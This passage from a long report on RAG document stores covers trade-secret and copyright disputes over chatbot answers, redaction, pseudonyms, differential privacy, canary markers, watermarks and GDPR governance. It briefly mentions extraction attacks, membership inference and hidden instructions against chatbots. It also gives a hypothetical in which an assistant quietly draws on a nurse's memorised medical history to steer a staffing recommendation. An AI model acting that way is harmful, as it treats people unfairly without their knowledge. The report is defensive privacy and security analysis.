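No judge decided the point in that case, because OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025 after Doximity, which runs a professional network for doctors, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in a separate suit against Doximity. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, reported on 20 October 2026 that the two companies had settled that suit.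 OpenEvidence had settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, a year earlier (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025), and neither settlement sets a precedent.

Beck Reed Riden's 2026 article found no published decision on whether mass questioning of an AI system is improper acquisition, and it treats the effect of terms of service as an open question. If the pump firm's terms ban bulk questioning, a competitor who agrees to them and then questions the chatbot in bulk has broken a contract, but it is unclear whether that also makes the acquisition improper.

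A newer ruling concerns departing employees. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge dismissed claims against OpenAI by X.AI, Elon Musk's company. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. If an engineer used the staff assistant to gather design notes before joining a rival, the pump firm could sue the engineer, and the assistant's logs would be useful evidence. To win against the rival, the firm would need evidence that the rival did more than ask about the engineer's old job.

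### If any polite question would have worked

Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, asks whether details that a chatbot freely provides can still be a trade secret. There is a good argument that they can't. A chatbot answers the public's questions on its operator's behalf, much as a receptionist does. If a receptionist read design notes to every caller who asked, the company could hardly claim that it had taken reasonable steps to protect them.

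This argument is very hard to answer in a case like that of the French time-tracking company, whose chatbot offered UpGuard the whole ticket file in reply to a greeting. It is weaker where someone had to work around a protection. As Brasher puts it, reasonable precautions do not stop being reasonable because a defendant "found a way to circumvent them". A false identity or a long series of prompts designed to defeat a filter would help the pump firm show that it had not given the notes away.

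What counts as reasonable can also change. Researchers have been publishing high extraction rates since 2024, so a firm can no longer say it had no reason to expect extraction attempts. A court might now ask whether the firm tested its chatbot against known attacks before connecting it to anything valuable.

### Copying licensed works into the store

The pump firm makes its first new copies of a licensed standard when it splits the text into chunks. It makes another copy each time the retriever pastes a chunk into a prompt, another when an answer quotes the chunk, and another when that answer is logged.

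The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, released a "pre-publication" version of its report on generative AI in May 2025, according to Sidley's *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says the report concludes that RAG involves reproducing copyrighted works. Another summary, on Mondaq, adds that this may be prima facie infringement, which means infringement unless the operator has a defence.

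The main US defence to a copyright claim is fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. In a report that does not bind judges, the US Copyright Office thought retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) less likely to qualify when its purpose is to produce summaries or shortened versions of the retrieved works rather than links to them.

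In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), a federal appeals court ruled on 29 September 2026 against ROSS, which had built an AI legal search engine using thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors write for its Westlaw service. Contractors turned headnotes into questions, paired them with passages from court opinions, and used the pairs to train the search engine. ROSS showed its users only the opinions, which nobody owns. The court still held that its use of 2,243 headnotes was not fair, because ROSS used them for a very similar purpose and meant to compete directly with Westlaw.

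Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the Third Circuit's decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Madigan (2026), writing for a rights-holders' group in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, expects it to hurt other AI companies. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not cover wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. That objection matters for technical standards because there may be only a few sensible ways to write "the alarm must sound within five seconds".

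A RAG store is harder to defend than ROSS's product in one respect, because it can show users the publisher's own text. However, the pump firm is not trying to sell standards, which should help its defence. Its situation is closer to that in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), where a federal appeals court held that an oil company's researcher could not rely on fair use when he photocopied journal articles for his files. Texaco did not compete with the journals either, but it could have paid for a licence to make the copies. If the standards publisher sells licences for AI search, the firm's fair-use defence has the same weakness.

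Standards that have become part of the law are a partial exception. The U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) summarises a case in which the company UpCodes posted standards for building materials online, free and word for word. The Third Circuit agreed that UpCodes would probably succeed with a fair-use defence. The ruling was preliminary and concerned standards that legislation had adopted, which the court said are the only ones UpCodes publishes.

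The firm must follow the licence it signed, whatever copyright law allows. A licence that permits 20 engineers to read a PDF probably does not permit a public chatbot to quote the text to hospitals, and it may not even permit an index that all staff can search. A publisher can sue for breach of contract as well as for copying. Mondaq reports that in March 2026 a federal judge held that copyright law did not displace the online forum Reddit's claims against Anthropic over the use of Reddit's content for training. The claims included breach of contract, and the judge sent the case back to a state court.

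The EU has no general fair-use defence, only a list of specific exceptions. The most relevant one lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has opted out. Text and data mining is automated analysis to produce information such as patterns and trends. The pump firm could argue that computing embeddings is mining, but it would find it harder to justify keeping readable chunks for a chatbot to repeat. The exception also covers only making copies, not showing them to the public.

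In 2024 the EU Court of Justice ordered the European Commission to give the public access to certain standards that form part of EU law. But the case was about access to official documents, and the court did not give companies a right to load the standards into a chatbot.

### Quotations and summaries in answers

An answer can infringe copyright even if the firm had permission to store the text. In *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, news publishers are suing the Canadian AI company Cohere over answers from its Command models. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) explains that Command's RAG feature draws on outside sources, including the publishers' websites. The publishers complain of full copies, long excerpts and "substitutive summaries", which give readers enough of an article that they don't need to visit the original.

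Cohere argued that many of its summaries only restated facts in new sentences. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025) reports that the judge rejected this argument on 13 November 2025 and let the claim proceed. She decided only whether the publishers' allegations, if true, could amount to infringement. The publishers' trade body, News/Media Alliance, notes that Cohere had not challenged the claims over full copies, long excerpts or the copying in RAG itself, so the ruling did not address them.

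A month later, a judge in the same court allowed claims over the output of OpenAI's models to go forward. Sookman (2025) adds that the judge rejected a separate claim about robots.txt, a file website owners use to ask automated visitors to stay away from parts of a site. The judge found that ignoring the file did not break the US ban on circumventing technical protections. A firm whose assistant fetches web pages could still be liable for copying their content.

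These rulings limit the usefulness of summarising, which an earlier section described as a defence against extraction. A summary that gives a valve's required operating temperature repeats a fact, which copyright does not protect. One that condenses a whole chapter in its original order, with the same examples, is much closer to what the publishers complain of. Turning retrieval off does not solve the problem either. Loeb & Loeb report that Command, asked for a particular article without RAG, often invents one under the publisher's name, and the publishers are also suing over these invented articles under trademark law.

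In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice held that copying just 11 words may infringe copyright if they express the author's own intellectual creation. The bare requirements in a standard may not meet that test, but its explanatory passages are more likely to. In *Like Company v Google Ireland*, a Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice in 2025 how copyright applies to a chatbot's answers based on a news publisher's text. The referral suggests that national judges do not think existing law clearly answers the question.

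### Documents that belong to clients

A consultancy whose assistant shows one client's plans to another client's team can be liable for breach of contract even if no intellectual-property right covers the plans. A plan to close a factory, for example, may be too widely known to be a trade secret, and copyright does not cover the fact of the closure. If the contract forbids sending documents to subcontractors, passing chunks of them to an outside company that hosts the language model could also be a breach.

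If the plan is a trade secret, the second client may face liability too. In the US, using a trade secret can be misappropriation if the user knows, or has reason to know, that it came from someone with a duty to keep it secret.

Lawyers and doctors have a duty of secrecy even if the contract does not mention it. The American Bar Association warned in a 2024 ethics opinion that an AI tool that learns from its inputs could reveal one client's information to colleagues working for another client, even if only one firm uses the tool. A shared document store creates the same risk even if the tool does not learn from its inputs. In Germany, a lawyer or doctor who discloses a client's secret without authority commits a crime. Since 2017, German law has let them share what is necessary with outside service providers, but they must bind those providers to secrecy.

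### What money can repair

If the pump firm copies a standard without permission, it can delete the chunks and pay the publisher, who still owns the copyright and can keep selling the standard. In the US, a publisher that registered its copyright in time can claim $750 to $30,000 per work without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. Courts count works rather than chunks or answers, so if the firm's 1,000 chunks of standards come from 20 documents, it could owe $15,000 to $600,000, or up to $3 million for wilful infringement.

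A court can order a competitor to stop using a leaked design note and to compensate the firm, as one did in Compulife's case, but it cannot make the note secret again. The competitor's engineers will still know why the valve failed and will avoid the same mistake, perhaps without meaning to. If someone has posted the note publicly, manufacturers who had no part in the leak can read it too, and the firm will usually have no claim against them.

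## Removing, replacing or masking sensitive content

Courts cannot make a leaked secret private again, so organisations have good reason to limit what a leak could contain. They can leave documents out of the store, remove or replace the sensitive parts, or rewrite whole documents. They can also keep the documents as they are and add randomness to the answers, so that no single record has much influence on them.

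### Leaving documents out

If the pump firm gives its public chatbot a separate store of only manuals and tickets, users can't retrieve a personnel file or design note through it, even if a filter fails or someone asks a clever question. Nurses still get the information they need, and staff can keep using the full store.

The tickets are harder to leave out because they contain answers to real questions, but the 30,000 ticket chunks probably describe a much smaller number of faults. An engineer could write one article per fault, giving the cause and the repair, and the firm could then drop the tickets. The chatbot would no longer have information about rare faults that nobody had written up.

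Leaving a document out of the store does not remove its contents from other documents. A support reply may quote a design note, and a saved answer may quote a ticket. Data-protection law also requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need (see the next section).

### Redacting names and numbers

Redaction software finds personal details in a text and deletes them or replaces them with labels such as "[name]". Simple rules can find email addresses and telephone numbers. Finding names usually requires a language model, since "May" can be a person or a month. The firm has to redact the text before it computes the embeddings, because an attacker may be able to reconstruct a name from the embedding of the original text.

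Sometimes the system needs personal details to find the right chunk, for example when an employee looks up one customer's tickets. Bodea and colleagues point out that protection may then have to come after the search. In that case, the store still contains the names.

Suppose the firm receives this ticket:

> Karin Holt, nurse in charge of nights, burns unit, Hillside Hospital, 555 0142. Pump 12 gave the blocked-line alarm again on Monday 9 March, but the line was clear. That's the second time since I came back from sick leave.

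The software removes her name and number. With invented but realistic staff numbers, the remaining details still lead to her:

| Detail left in the ticket | Nurses who fit all the details so far |
|---|---|
| Works at Hillside Hospital | 600 |
| Works in the burns unit | 25 |
| Is in charge of nights | 3 |
| Worked on 9 March | 1 |

Anyone with the unit's rota can identify Holt and learn that she has been on sick leave. The firm could also remove the hospital, the unit and the date, but its engineers may need those details to notice that one delivery of pumps is failing.

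Opinions differ on how much identifying detail is harmless. In their tests of random projection, Yao and colleagues gave an example of non-sensitive text that refers to a court applicant only by his initials, year of birth and the first letter of his town. Someone who knows him might still recognise him. Yao and colleagues also note that whole sentences can be private, which simple masking does not address. Holt's remark about sick leave, for example, contains no name or number to mask. Redaction is even less useful for trade secrets, because the secret in a design note is the explanation itself.

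There is little published evidence on how much redaction reduces leakage from RAG stores, so the firm would have to test its own tickets. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 random names and numbers and finds that the software caught them all. The miss rate is then probably below 1%, since a 1% rate would produce a sample with no misses only about 5% of the time. But if each ticket chunk contains one name and one number, a 1% miss rate would still leave 600 names and numbers in the store.

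### Consistent pseudonyms

Software can replace a name with a substitute, such as "Customer 4417", instead of deleting it. If it uses the same substitute each time, an engineer can see that one nurse has reported the same alarm three times, perhaps because the first repair failed. The firm keeps the list linking substitutes to names in a place the chatbot cannot search. Because the firm can still use that list to identify the nurse, the tickets remain personal data in its hands.

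Using the same pseudonym throughout also helps anyone trying to identify her. One ticket might give her hospital, another her shift and a third her sick leave. The pseudonym links the tickets, so anyone who recognises Customer 4417 in one can recognise her in all of them. A new pseudonym for each ticket would prevent this, but it would also hide the repeated fault.

If software replaces real names with realistic invented ones rather than labels such as "[NAME]", a reader cannot tell which names are real when the software misses a few. But if it also replaces telephone numbers with invented ones, the chatbot may give one to a nurse, who may then ring a stranger.

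Software can also choose the substitutes at random. *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots* (2025) describes LPRAG, a method that alters only the private details in a text. More randomness gives stronger privacy but makes the text less useful, which may be acceptable for a telephone number but not for a drug dose.

### Rewriting the whole store

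A synthetic rewrite replaces every document with new text that keeps the useful content. *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (2024) does this in two stages. A language model first writes a new text from selected attributes of the original, which for Holt's ticket might be the pump model, the alarm and the fact that the line was clear. Two AI agents then revise the text over several rounds.

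Researchers dispute whether such rewrites protect privacy. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) objects that the rewrites have no formal guarantee and remain vulnerable to strong attacks. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) also points to the missing guarantee. Yao and colleagues cite a finding that synthetic data alone does not fully prevent leakage.

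The critics are right that rewriting does not guarantee the removal of rare details. The model might keep "a nurse just back from sick leave" in a ticket as useful background. But a rewrite may still leak little, and it can remove clues that redaction software does not look for. Rewriting can also introduce mistakes, so the firm should leave its manuals, which contain no personal data, unchanged.

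### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a system outputs. Let *D* be the firm's store and *D′* the same store without Holt's ticket. *M* is the system that produces an answer, partly at random, and *S* is any set of possible answers, such as all those that mention sick leave. The system is differentially private if

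$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for every pair of stores that differ in one record, in either order, and for every *S*. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. Suppose that, without Holt's ticket, 1% of answers to some question would mention sick leave. If δ is negligible, an ε of 1 allows at most 2.7% with her ticket, because *e* is about 2.7. An ε of 10 allows a factor of about 22,000, which in this case is no limit at all.

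The second number, δ (delta), allows for a small chance of failure and must be very small in a large store. For example, a system that published each of the 30,000 ticket chunks with a probability of 0.001 would satisfy the definition with a δ of 0.001, even though it would publish about 30 chunks in full.

The definition also limits membership inference. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026), a survey by a co-developer of two of the systems it covers, gives bounds for δ = 0. These imply that if a document is equally likely to be in the store or not, an attacker can correctly guess whether it is there at most 73% of the time at ε = 1, but up to 99.995% of the time at ε = 10.

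Actual attacks have been much less successful than the bound for ε = 10 allows. In two studies at that setting, attacks ranked a document from the store above one from outside it 45% to 53% of the time, compared with 61% to 66% without protection. Guessing would give 50%. Zhang points out that these results describe particular attacks on particular data, and that an ε of 10 does not guarantee them.

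### Answering by vote

*Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (Koga, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that chooses each word of an answer by vote. Suppose a nurse asks what to check when the blocked-line alarm sounds. The retriever fetches 50 tickets, and the software gives each one to a separate copy of the language model. Each copy proposes the next word, and the software adds random noise to the vote counts and outputs the word with the highest result. If 35 copies propose "clamp" and one proposes "Holt", the output is almost certainly "clamp". Removing one ticket changes at most one vote, and the noise hides the difference.

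Every vote uses up some of the privacy budget, the total ε that the operator allows. In one example, the system had to say what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, and its budget ran out after "The Great Gatsby is a". An improved version first checks whether about half of the copies agree with the word that the model would choose without documents. If they do, it outputs that word and saves the budget for words that depend on the store. This version mostly beat a model without retrieval once ε reached 10 per answer.

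Yao and colleagues tested the improved version against extraction attacks. The attacks extracted 358 items from an unprotected store of web text, compared with none at ε = 1, 79 at ε = 10 and 203 at ε = 20. How much the protection reduced answer quality depended heavily on the language model. On questions about human-rights cases, the answer score at ε = 1 fell from 97.3 to 88.4 with a model of 4 billion parameters, but from 97.2 to 1.7 with a model of 1 billion. Yao and colleagues argue that a formal guarantee may be more than a firm needs to stop current attacks. That is reasonable for a store of low-risk tickets, but protection that stops current attacks may not stop new ones.

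### A budget for many answers

A guarantee for one answer weakens as the system gives more of them, because an attacker can combine what each answer reveals. Under basic composition, the simplest rule for adding up the loss, the ε values of the separate answers add up. For 100 answers at ε = 1 each,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}\le\sum_{t=1}^{100}\varepsilon_t=100\times 1=100$$

The δ values add up in the same way. A total ε of 100 allows a factor of *e*<sup>100</sup>, a number with 44 digits, so the guarantee is meaningless.

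More exact accounting lowers the total ε only a little. Zhang calculates that the best general method lowers it from 100 to about 83.5 if the operator accepts a δ of one in a million. At ε = 2 per answer, the method lowers the total only from 200 to 199.6.

Giving each document its own privacy budget reduces the total ε more. In Wu and colleagues' method, the system draws on a document's budget only when the document is relevant enough to a question, and stops using the document once its budget runs out. The total ε then depends on how often the system may use any one document, not on the number of questions. With a total ε of 10, the method answered 100 questions and, in most cases, was more accurate than a model without retrieval. Adding up the ε of separate answers would have required a total of more than 1,000 for comparable accuracy.

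To achieve this, they allowed the system to use each document for only one question, which suits unrelated questions better than a support chatbot. Suppose that a quarter of the pump firm's customers ask about the blocked-line alarm. A ticket about that alarm has only a 6% chance of still being available after ten questions:

$$0.75^{10}\approx 0.06$$

Wu and colleagues suggest adding earlier answers to the store, which costs no further budget because those answers are already private.

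In *Only Pay What You Must Spend*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) sort the documents into topics and limit how many questions may use each topic. Their system uses the private documents only when the language model's prediction of the next word is uncertain, and it uses privacy budget only for the difference the documents make. They compared it with Wu and colleagues' method on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage answered correctly, where ε applies to all 100 answers together.

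| System | Small model, ε = 1 | Small model, ε = 10 | Larger model, ε = 1 | Larger model, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 31 | 31 | 79 | 79 |
| Budget for each document | 17 | 39 | 63 | 78 |
| Limit for each topic | 40 | 51 | 83 | 85 |
| Retrieval without protection | 60 | 60 | 85 | 85 |

The results for the larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, look excellent, but it could answer most of the questions without retrieval, so retrieval could add only six points. The results for the small model, OPT-1.3B, are a better guide for the pump firm, because no model has been trained on the firm's tickets. With OPT-1.3B, the new method achieved about a third of the possible gain at ε = 1 and about two-thirds at ε = 10. The method allows only five questions per topic. The 100 varied test questions never reached that limit, but the firm's customers could reach it in a morning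 by asking about the blocked-line alarm.

Another method, from *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang and Wang, 2026), protects keywords instead of whole answers. A language model writes 80 draft answers, each from a different document, and the system counts how many drafts contain each word. If a test with added random noise finds a clear gap between the most common words and the rest, the system releases the most common words, and the model writes the final answer from them and the question. If the test fails, the model answers without the documents.

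The experiments used ε values of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 on 100 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the score for word overlap with the correct answers on Natural Questions was 21.7 out of 100 without retrieval, 22.6 at ε = 2 and 25.2 at ε = 8. On TriviaQA, it rose from 55.1 without retrieval to 56.9 at ε = 5. These gains are small, and at ε = 1 the method often did no better on Natural Questions than a model without retrieval. Each ε covers only one answer, so 100 answers at ε = 8 could add up to a total ε of 800.

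### When only one document has the answer

An operator can avoid losing some privacy with each answer by building a private store of synthetic texts once. Mori and colleagues group documents by shared keywords, then have a language model rewrite each group as one new text. The model chooses each word by combining predictions based on each document in the group, with limits on how far any one document can shift the choice. The chatbot searches only the new texts, so further questions cause no further privacy loss. When its documents change, the operator has to regenerate the affected texts, which causes some additional loss.

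They tested this on invented medical records, with a total ε of 10. Without protection, patients' full names appeared 4 to 22 times in the answers to 1,000 ordinary questions, depending on the language model, and 81 to 90 times in the answers to 100 questions designed to extract them. With the synthetic store, the average counts were at most 2.4 for the ordinary questions and 1.25 for the extraction questions. Accuracy at naming the right disease fell from 85–87% to 61–67%.

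Those averages combine very different results for common and rare diseases. The next table gives one language model's accuracy by the number of documents that named the disease. It compares the synthetic store with the earlier method from *RAG with Differential Privacy* (2024), which protects each answer separately, here at ε = 10 per answer.

| Documents naming the disease | Synthetic store | Protecting each answer |
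|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 30–60 | 25.8% | 13.7% |
| 60–90 | 64.2% | 41.8% |
| 90–120 | 72.4% | 62.6% |
| 120–150 | 75.9% | 81.2% |
| More than 150 | 79.1% | 75.1% |

Both methods fail on rare diseases because differential privacy has to limit how much any one document can influence the answer. Suppose an engineer asks what fixed pump 12 at Hillside, and only one ticket has the answer. If the system would guess correctly 1% of the time without that ticket, then at ε = 1 it can be right at most 2.7% of the time with it. The limit that hides Holt's sick leave also hides this repair. This is a problem for RAG chatbots because people often use them to find the one document that answers their question.

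Mori and colleagues consider the failure on rare diseases reasonable, since reliable answers would reveal that patients with those diseases exist. Koga and colleagues excluded questions with fewer than 20 relevant documents from their main tests because their method would probably fail on them. Their published accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well the method answers such questions, which may be the ones for which a firm most needs its store.

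The pump firm could avoid part of the conflict by searching its public manuals normally and using differential privacy only for the tickets. A nurse would get exact instructions from the manual and general patterns from the tickets, but not the details of any individual ticket.

### Facts that appear in many documents

The guarantee usually covers one document, while a person may appear in many. If Holt has filed 20 tickets, removing her from the store changes 20 records. Zhang shows that a guarantee of ε = 10 for each document then gives her a general guarantee of only

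$$20\times 10=200$$

Combining each person's records into one document would solve this, but the firm would have to identify every person in every record, including those a ticket mentions only in passing.

Facts that appear in many documents also pass the vote. If 40 of the 50 retrieved tickets mention that a valve fails in the cold, the system will state it, even though it protects each ticket individually. Differential privacy is therefore a poor way to protect a trade secret that many documents discuss.

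The guarantee also fails if the chatbot displays its sources. The chatbot can never display Holt's ticket if the store lacks it, so the definition allows the chatbot to display the ticket with a probability of at most δ when the store contains it. The firm has to choose between this guarantee and the source links that help nurses spot an outdated notice.

### Marking a store to show copying

Marking can help an owner show that somebody copied its store, though it does not prevent a leak. The simplest mark is a planted document containing an invented fact, like the fake streets some mapmakers have drawn. The pump firm might add a ticket about a fictional accessory with an orange cap. If a rival's chatbot also describes the cap as orange, that detail may have come from the firm's store.

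One match could be luck, so the firm would plant several markers. Suppose it plants 20 and chooses each invented detail at random from ten possibilities. A chatbot that has never seen the markers should guess about two correctly. The chance that it gets eight or more right is

$$\sum_{i=8}^{20}\binom{20}{i}\,0.1^{i}\,0.9^{20-i}\approx 0.0004$$

The firm should test the detector on chatbots that it knows have copied the store and on others that it knows have not, including some built from the same public manuals. As with membership inference, the false-positive rate matters most, because a false accusation could harm an innocent company.

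Markers work best against someone who copies the whole database. An attacker who extracts 365 of the 42,000 manual and ticket chunks, as in the earlier estimate, has about a 16% chance of taking at least one of the 20 markers. Markers are also false documents, so the firm must choose subjects that no nurse will ask about.

A watermark is a statistical pattern in the wording. The firm has a language model rewrite its texts with a slight preference for words from a secret half of the vocabulary. Ordinary text would contain about 200 of these words in every 400. If 400 words from a rival's chatbot contain 240, the excess is four standard deviations, which would happen by chance about three times in 100,000:

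$$z=\frac{240-200}{\sqrt{400\times 0.5\times 0.5}}=4$$

Paraphrasing weakens the pattern because it replaces the chosen words. If the rival's model replaces half of the words without following the preference, the count falls to about 220 and the excess to two standard deviations. Chance would produce an excess that large about 2% of the time, and the firm would need 1,600 words to regain its original level of confidence. Invented facts survive paraphrasing better. A reworded ticket may still describe an orange cap, although a summary may leave it out.

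## Data-governance rules and how well they work

Even after redaction, most stores contain personal data, as Holt's ticket showed. In the EU, the pump firm therefore has to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what data it may store, who may use the data and how long the firm may keep it. In October 2025 the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's data-protection authorities, set out how the GDPR applies to RAG. Courts don't have to follow this guidance, but the authorities that wrote it enforce the GDPR in Germany.

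### What the law asks of a store

The firm collected Holt's ticket to repair a pump. When it computes an embedding of the ticket and saves it in a vector database, it processes her data again and needs a legal basis for doing so. For a support chatbot, the most likely basis is "legitimate interests", which lets a company use personal data unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh its own. The authorities accept that RAG can help an operator pass this test if it adds safeguards beyond those the law already requires. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Generation Technology* (2025), expects more accurate answers and visible sources to help too, but both mainly benefit the person asking, and an accurate answer can still disclose Holt's telephone number.

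The law also limits how the firm may use data, according to the purpose for which it collected the data. The German authorities ask operators to check whether embedding a text still serves that purpose, since embedding prepares the text for a language model and makes it searchable by meaning. They leave the answer open. The firm has a fairly good case for using Holt's ticket to fix the next pump with the same fault, but a poor case for using it to find out which nurses complain most. Separate roles and separate parts of the store, described in an earlier section, help keep such uses apart.

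Under the rule of data minimisation, operators should index only the documents they need, after removing unnecessary personal data. They may also be able to use a smaller language model, because the documents supply the facts. A smaller model may have memorised less about people, and operators may be able to run it on their own computers instead of sending chunks to an outside company.

People have the right to see their data, have errors corrected and, in many cases, have the data deleted. The authorities think operators can usually honor these rights for documents, database entries, questions and answers. Each entry in a vector database has an address, so ordinary deletion software can remove it, and the firm can set it to expire on a given date. Data in a model's weights is much harder to correct or erase.

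### When the model already knows the person

The Datenschutzkonferenz also warns that a model may link retrieved data with personal data it learned in training. Operators seldom know what a model has memorised about people, and the answer may not show the link.

Suppose a local newspaper once interviewed Holt about recovering from alcoholism, and the article was in the model's training data. A manager asks the staff assistant whether Holt is a good person to test a new pump. The ticket mentions sick leave, and the assistant recommends somebody "more dependable" without giving a reason. The firm had no lawful purpose for using her medical history, and nobody reading the answer could tell that it had influenced the recommendation.

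The authorities want operators to look for countermeasures at the design stage but do not name any. The firm could replace names with pseudonyms before the chunks reach the model, but her hospital and ward might still identify her. An assistant with web search can identify her more directly by looking her up. The authorities require operators to check outside sources for lawfulness and accuracy, and they say web search usually fails this requirement.

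### Are health records safe in a store?

The German authorities accept health data in a document store partly because the data does not stay in the model permanently. The extraction results support their confidence for only some systems.

A permission filter that limits a patient's chatbot to her own file protects other patients, because an extraction attack can return only what she could already read. The filter offers no such protection when every user may search every patient's consultations, and Zeng and colleagues extracted many consultations from a store of that kind. Keeping a text out of the model's weights does not protect it once it has been added to the prompt.

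The guidance also assumes that one organisation runs the whole system on its own computers, but many organisations do not. Its examples of attacks on the store are membership inference and poisoning. Hidden instructions deserve at least as much attention because they take effect with a legitimate user's access rights. The authorities' conclusion is reasonable for a hospital assistant that shows doctors only their own patients' records and cannot send data out, but it is too generous for a health store that many people search without limits on what each person can see.

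Testing a system is a better basis for confidence than its design alone. In *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) tells the EU institutions it oversees to test whether a RAG system leaks personal data from its knowledge base, but it does not specify how.

### A programme in nine steps

In its February 2026 guidance on AI agents, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD) calls an information-governance framework the most important measure an organisation can adopt. For a document store, such a framework could have nine steps. Most of the failures listed in the last column have already occurred.

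| Step | What the pump firm does | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the stores | Records every store, its sources and a named owner | A forgotten prototype stays online without a password |
| 2. Classify documents | Labels them before indexing | A connector brings in salary lists along with the manuals |
| 3. Review permissions | Has owners check who can open each folder | An employee's ordinary question turns up a redundancy plan |
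| 4. Set retention periods | Gives tickets, logs and saved answers an expiry date | An old draft misleads a customer |
| 5. Carry deletions through | Removes chunks, embeddings, cached answers and log entries | A deleted record reappears in an answer |
| 6. Bind vendors | Limits by contract what they keep and for how long | A supplier exposes a copy that the firm has lost track of |
| 7. Plant test documents | Tries to retrieve them from accounts that should not see them | A filter fails although its settings look correct |
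| 8. Monitor queries | Counts how many different chunks each visitor receives | A competitor copies the tickets with ordinary questions |
| 9. Prepare for incidents | Decides who can switch the chatbot off and who answers warnings | A leaked file stays online for weeks after the first warning |

The list in step 1 is more useful if it also records what each system can do. Iglesias, in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, describes the AEPD's "Rule of 2", under which a system should never combine uncontrolled input, sensitive information and autonomous actions. The same combination also makes hidden instructions dangerous, so the firm should start with any system that has all three.

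Classification is hardest for emails, meeting notes and reports, which have no fixed format. The AEPD suggests automated labelling, but the software will make mistakes. If it mistook 2% of the firm's 3,000 personnel chunks for manuals, 60 would reach the public chatbot. The firm can reduce this risk by indexing only folders that an owner has approved and excluding unlabelled documents.

A permission review is more likely to be finished if it starts with the folders that most people can open. Suppose the firm has 3,000 shared folders, 300 of them open to all staff. At ten minutes each, the owners can check those 300 in 50 hours, while checking all 3,000 would take 500 hours. A reviewer should then sign in as an ordinary employee and ask the assistant about pay, illness and redundancies, because old sharing links can expose a file in a folder that looks private. Palmer quotes CoreView's chief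 executive, who blames "a decade of sharing links and permissions nobody cleaned up". The firm will have to repeat the review as people change jobs.

Short retention periods can conflict with monitoring. In an example from the EDPS, an institution keeps chatbot conversations for 30 days. If the pump firm did the same, a competitor who asked 20 questions a day would never have more than 600 in the log, and the firm might miss a copying effort that lasted a year. The firm could delete the conversations after 30 days but keep for longer a count of the chunks sent to each pseudonymous visitor. This count is still personal data if the firm can link it to someone, so it needs an expiry date too.

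Logs also accumulate at the vendors. The AEPD notes that a language model used for several tasks can gather records from all of them in one place. It recommends that such a component keep no prompts or answers, and that the organisation log each task separately under its own rules. Contracts need regular checks because online providers often change their terms or features. If the retriever uses an outside database, the user's question goes to another company, and Osborne Clarke warns that the operator may not know how long that company keeps it.

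### Deleting one nurse's data

Erasure is difficult even without a chatbot, and a RAG system adds more copies to find. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, studied erasure in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Delete and Disclose* reports that 32 authorities took part and 764 organisations answered a questionnaire. The Board found seven main problems. MLex's *Challenges to GDPR's right to erasure implementation identified by EU data watchdogs* (2026) lists some of them: missing internal procedures, ineffective anonymisation, trouble deleting data from backups and uncertainty about exceptions.

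Suppose Holt asks the pump firm on 1 June to delete everything it holds about her. She has filed 20 tickets, which the indexing software cut into 26 chunks, and three tickets from colleagues mention her by name. The firm has a month to respond, though the law allows longer for complex requests.

| Copy | How the firm finds it | What it does | Gone by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets, and the export used for indexing | Customer number, then a search for her name and telephone number | Deletes her 20 tickets and removes her details from the other three | 8 June |
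| Chunks and embeddings | Ticket numbers stored with the chunks | Deletes her 26 chunks and indexes the three edited tickets again | 9 June |
| Cached answers, agent memory and conversation logs | Chunk numbers recorded with each answer, plus a text search | Deletes the passages about her | 9 June |
| Prompts kept by the model's host | It cannot search them | Relies on a contract that limits storage to 30 days | 9 July |
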